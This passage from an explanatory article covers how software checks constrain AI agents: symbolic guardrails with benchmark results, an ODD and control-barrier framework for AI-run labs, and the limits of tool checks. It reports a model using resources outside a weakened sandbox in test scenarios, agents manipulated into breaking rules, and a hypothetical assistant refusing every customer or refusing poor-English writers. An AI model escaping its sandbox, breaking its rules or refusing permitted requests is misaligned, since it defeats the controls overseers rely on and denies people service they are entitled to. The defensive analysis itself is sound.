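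These rates are probably higher than in normal work, where an agent usually has a permitted way to finish the task. Pogorelec reports that in November 2026 a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, used resources from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) in 3.1% of test scenarios. That would be a low error rate for a chatbot, but an agent that carries out 1,000 tasks a day in comparable conditions would do so about 31 times a day. Engineers have to close the gaps in the sandbox as well as train the model not to use them.

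### Turning written rules into checks

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how many of an agent's rules ordinary software could enforce through checks they call symbolic guardrails. For example, before an airline agent cancels a ticket, a few lines of code can confirm that the ticket belongs to the customer and that the flight has not departed. If either condition fails, the software rejects the cancellation regardless of the model's output.

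A review of 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents found that 61% gave the agent no safety rules, so it had to infer what counted as safe. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term, so nobody could write a test for whether the agent complied.

They then analysed three sets of written rules. Two came from existing benchmarks, one for an airline's customer service and one for a voice assistant in a car. The third was for an assistant that handles medical records. The original benchmark had no safety rules, so Hong and colleagues used language models to write them. Of the 226 entries in the three sets, 126 were usable rules for the agent. The rest were not, for instance because they only gave background information. Software could enforce 93 of the 126 usable rules, or 74%.

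| Agent | Rules that software can enforce |
|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 |
| Car voice assistant | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 |

Nearly all of the 93 need only simple measures, such as checking the details of a tool call, asking the user to confirm, or replacing the model's reply with fixed text. Five need more complicated methods, such as tracking where information came from.

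Hong and colleagues implemented most of these checks and ran the agents with and without them. All the agents had the full rules in their system prompts.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
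| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks, no run broke these rules, because the software rejects every call that would break one. This result does not cover the 33 rules that software could not enforce. Task completion also rose in all four comparisons, although the increases for the airline were too small to be statistically significant. This result is more informative because the checks could have got in the agents' way. Hong and colleagues suggest that completion rose because a rejected call comes with an error message, which lets the agent try again in a permitted way. Without checks, the medical assistant broke a rule in 62% of runs in which simulated users tried to manipulate it into doing so.

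A check can also fail if it receives wrong information. In the airline example, the software compares the ticket's owner with a customer number that the agent supplies. If the agent supplies the wrong number, a match does not prove that the person in the chat owns the ticket. The refund shop should take the customer's identity from the login system, which the model cannot change.

The 33 other rules mostly concern tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, and common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and software cannot reliably detect such a request. Hong and colleagues point out that the airline could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". Software can enforce that rule, but it would deny compensation to a customer who writes "I want something for my trouble".

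### Why general-purpose agents are different

All five benchmarks with checkable rules for the whole agent were for domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for those tasks. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. Hong and colleagues think this is because nobody can list the rules in advance for an agent with open-ended tasks and broad access to a computer.

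The tools are part of the difficulty. The airline agent has 16, and engineers can consider what could go wrong with each one. A general-purpose agent may have a command line, a single tool that can delete files, send data or install other programs. Checking that tool would require predicting what an arbitrary command will do. Removing the command line simplifies the environment model, just as removing cyclists from the street does for the shuttle.

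If a model writes separate rules for each task that a general-purpose agent receives, the guarantee depends on that model. Most users would not want to write precise rules themselves for every request. Hong and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents remain too risky for the commercial settings they consider. They also note that 20 of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents lacked checkable rules, although such rules are feasible for such agents.

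### An ODD for an AI-run laboratory

The agent's actions are easier to limit when they change physical quantities. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework published in February, defines an ODD for laboratories in which a language model plans experiments and robots carry them out. The state x of the laboratory includes temperatures, pressures, the positions of equipment and the materials in stock. The ODD is the set of states that satisfy every one of m constraints:

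C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m}

If a reactor must stay at or below 80 °C and 3 bar, then c₁ is the temperature minus 80 and c₂ is the pressure minus 3. At 75 °C and 3.2 bar, c₁ is −5 but c₂ is 0.2, so the reactor is outside its ODD.

A control barrier function keeps the laboratory from crossing such a limit. It restricts how fast the state may approach the boundary, and the restriction tightens as the boundary gets closer. If the temperature is T and the model asks the heater to raise it by u degrees a minute, a simple version is

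u ≤ 0.5 × (80 − T)

At 60 °C, the heater may add up to 10 degrees a minute, so a request for 4 goes through unchanged. At 78 °C, the software cuts the same request to 1. These limits assume that only the heater changes the temperature. If the reaction itself adds 3 degrees a minute, the equipment has to cool the reactor by 2 degrees a minute at 78 °C, and the guarantee fails if it cannot.

Before an operation starts, the framework also simulates it and checks the predicted states against the ODD. In one example, the model plans to add all the catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the software rejects the plan, and the model proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

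Safe-SDL proposes a framework that has not been tested. Its validation section relies on existing laboratory platforms and on other researchers' benchmarks. Those benchmarks show that language models often miss laboratory hazards, which supports the case for enforced limits, but they do not measure how many accidents the framework would prevent or how many useful experiments it would block.

A laboratory system's record of its own state can also be wrong. Safe-SDL describes an automated synthesis that produced an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The instrument could not distinguish the two, so the system continued with the wrong material. The remedy was a second kind of measurement. A rule about which chemicals may be mixed could have helped only if the software had identified the chemical correctly.

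### What a limit on tools leaves open

A tool limit, such as the €100 refund limit, holds whatever the model decides, provided that every route to the forbidden action passes through the check and the check has correct data. Tool limits can also protect information. If the refund assistant can read only the logged-in customer's orders, it cannot reveal anyone else's address.

An action can be within the limit and still be wrong. For example, the €100 limit allows an €80 refund for goods that arrived undamaged. Hong and colleagues left ten enforceable medical rules out of their experiment because they lacked the expertise to fill in details such as the correct dosage units. Without those rules, a check might confirm that an order is for the right patient and still allow the wrong dose.

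A limit on payments also does not cover what an assistant tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled about the airline's policy. Fixed replies would have prevented this but made the chatbot less flexible, while filters and human review can miss errors.

A tool limit also cannot make an agent act when it should. If the refund assistant refused every customer, it would never refund more than €100 an order or reveal an address, and it would pass every check in the payment software. It would also pass if it refused only customers who write poor English, one of the harms that Khlaaf's checklist is meant to uncover. To detect such refusals, the shop would have to compare refusals across groups of customers and have an employee read some of the conversations.
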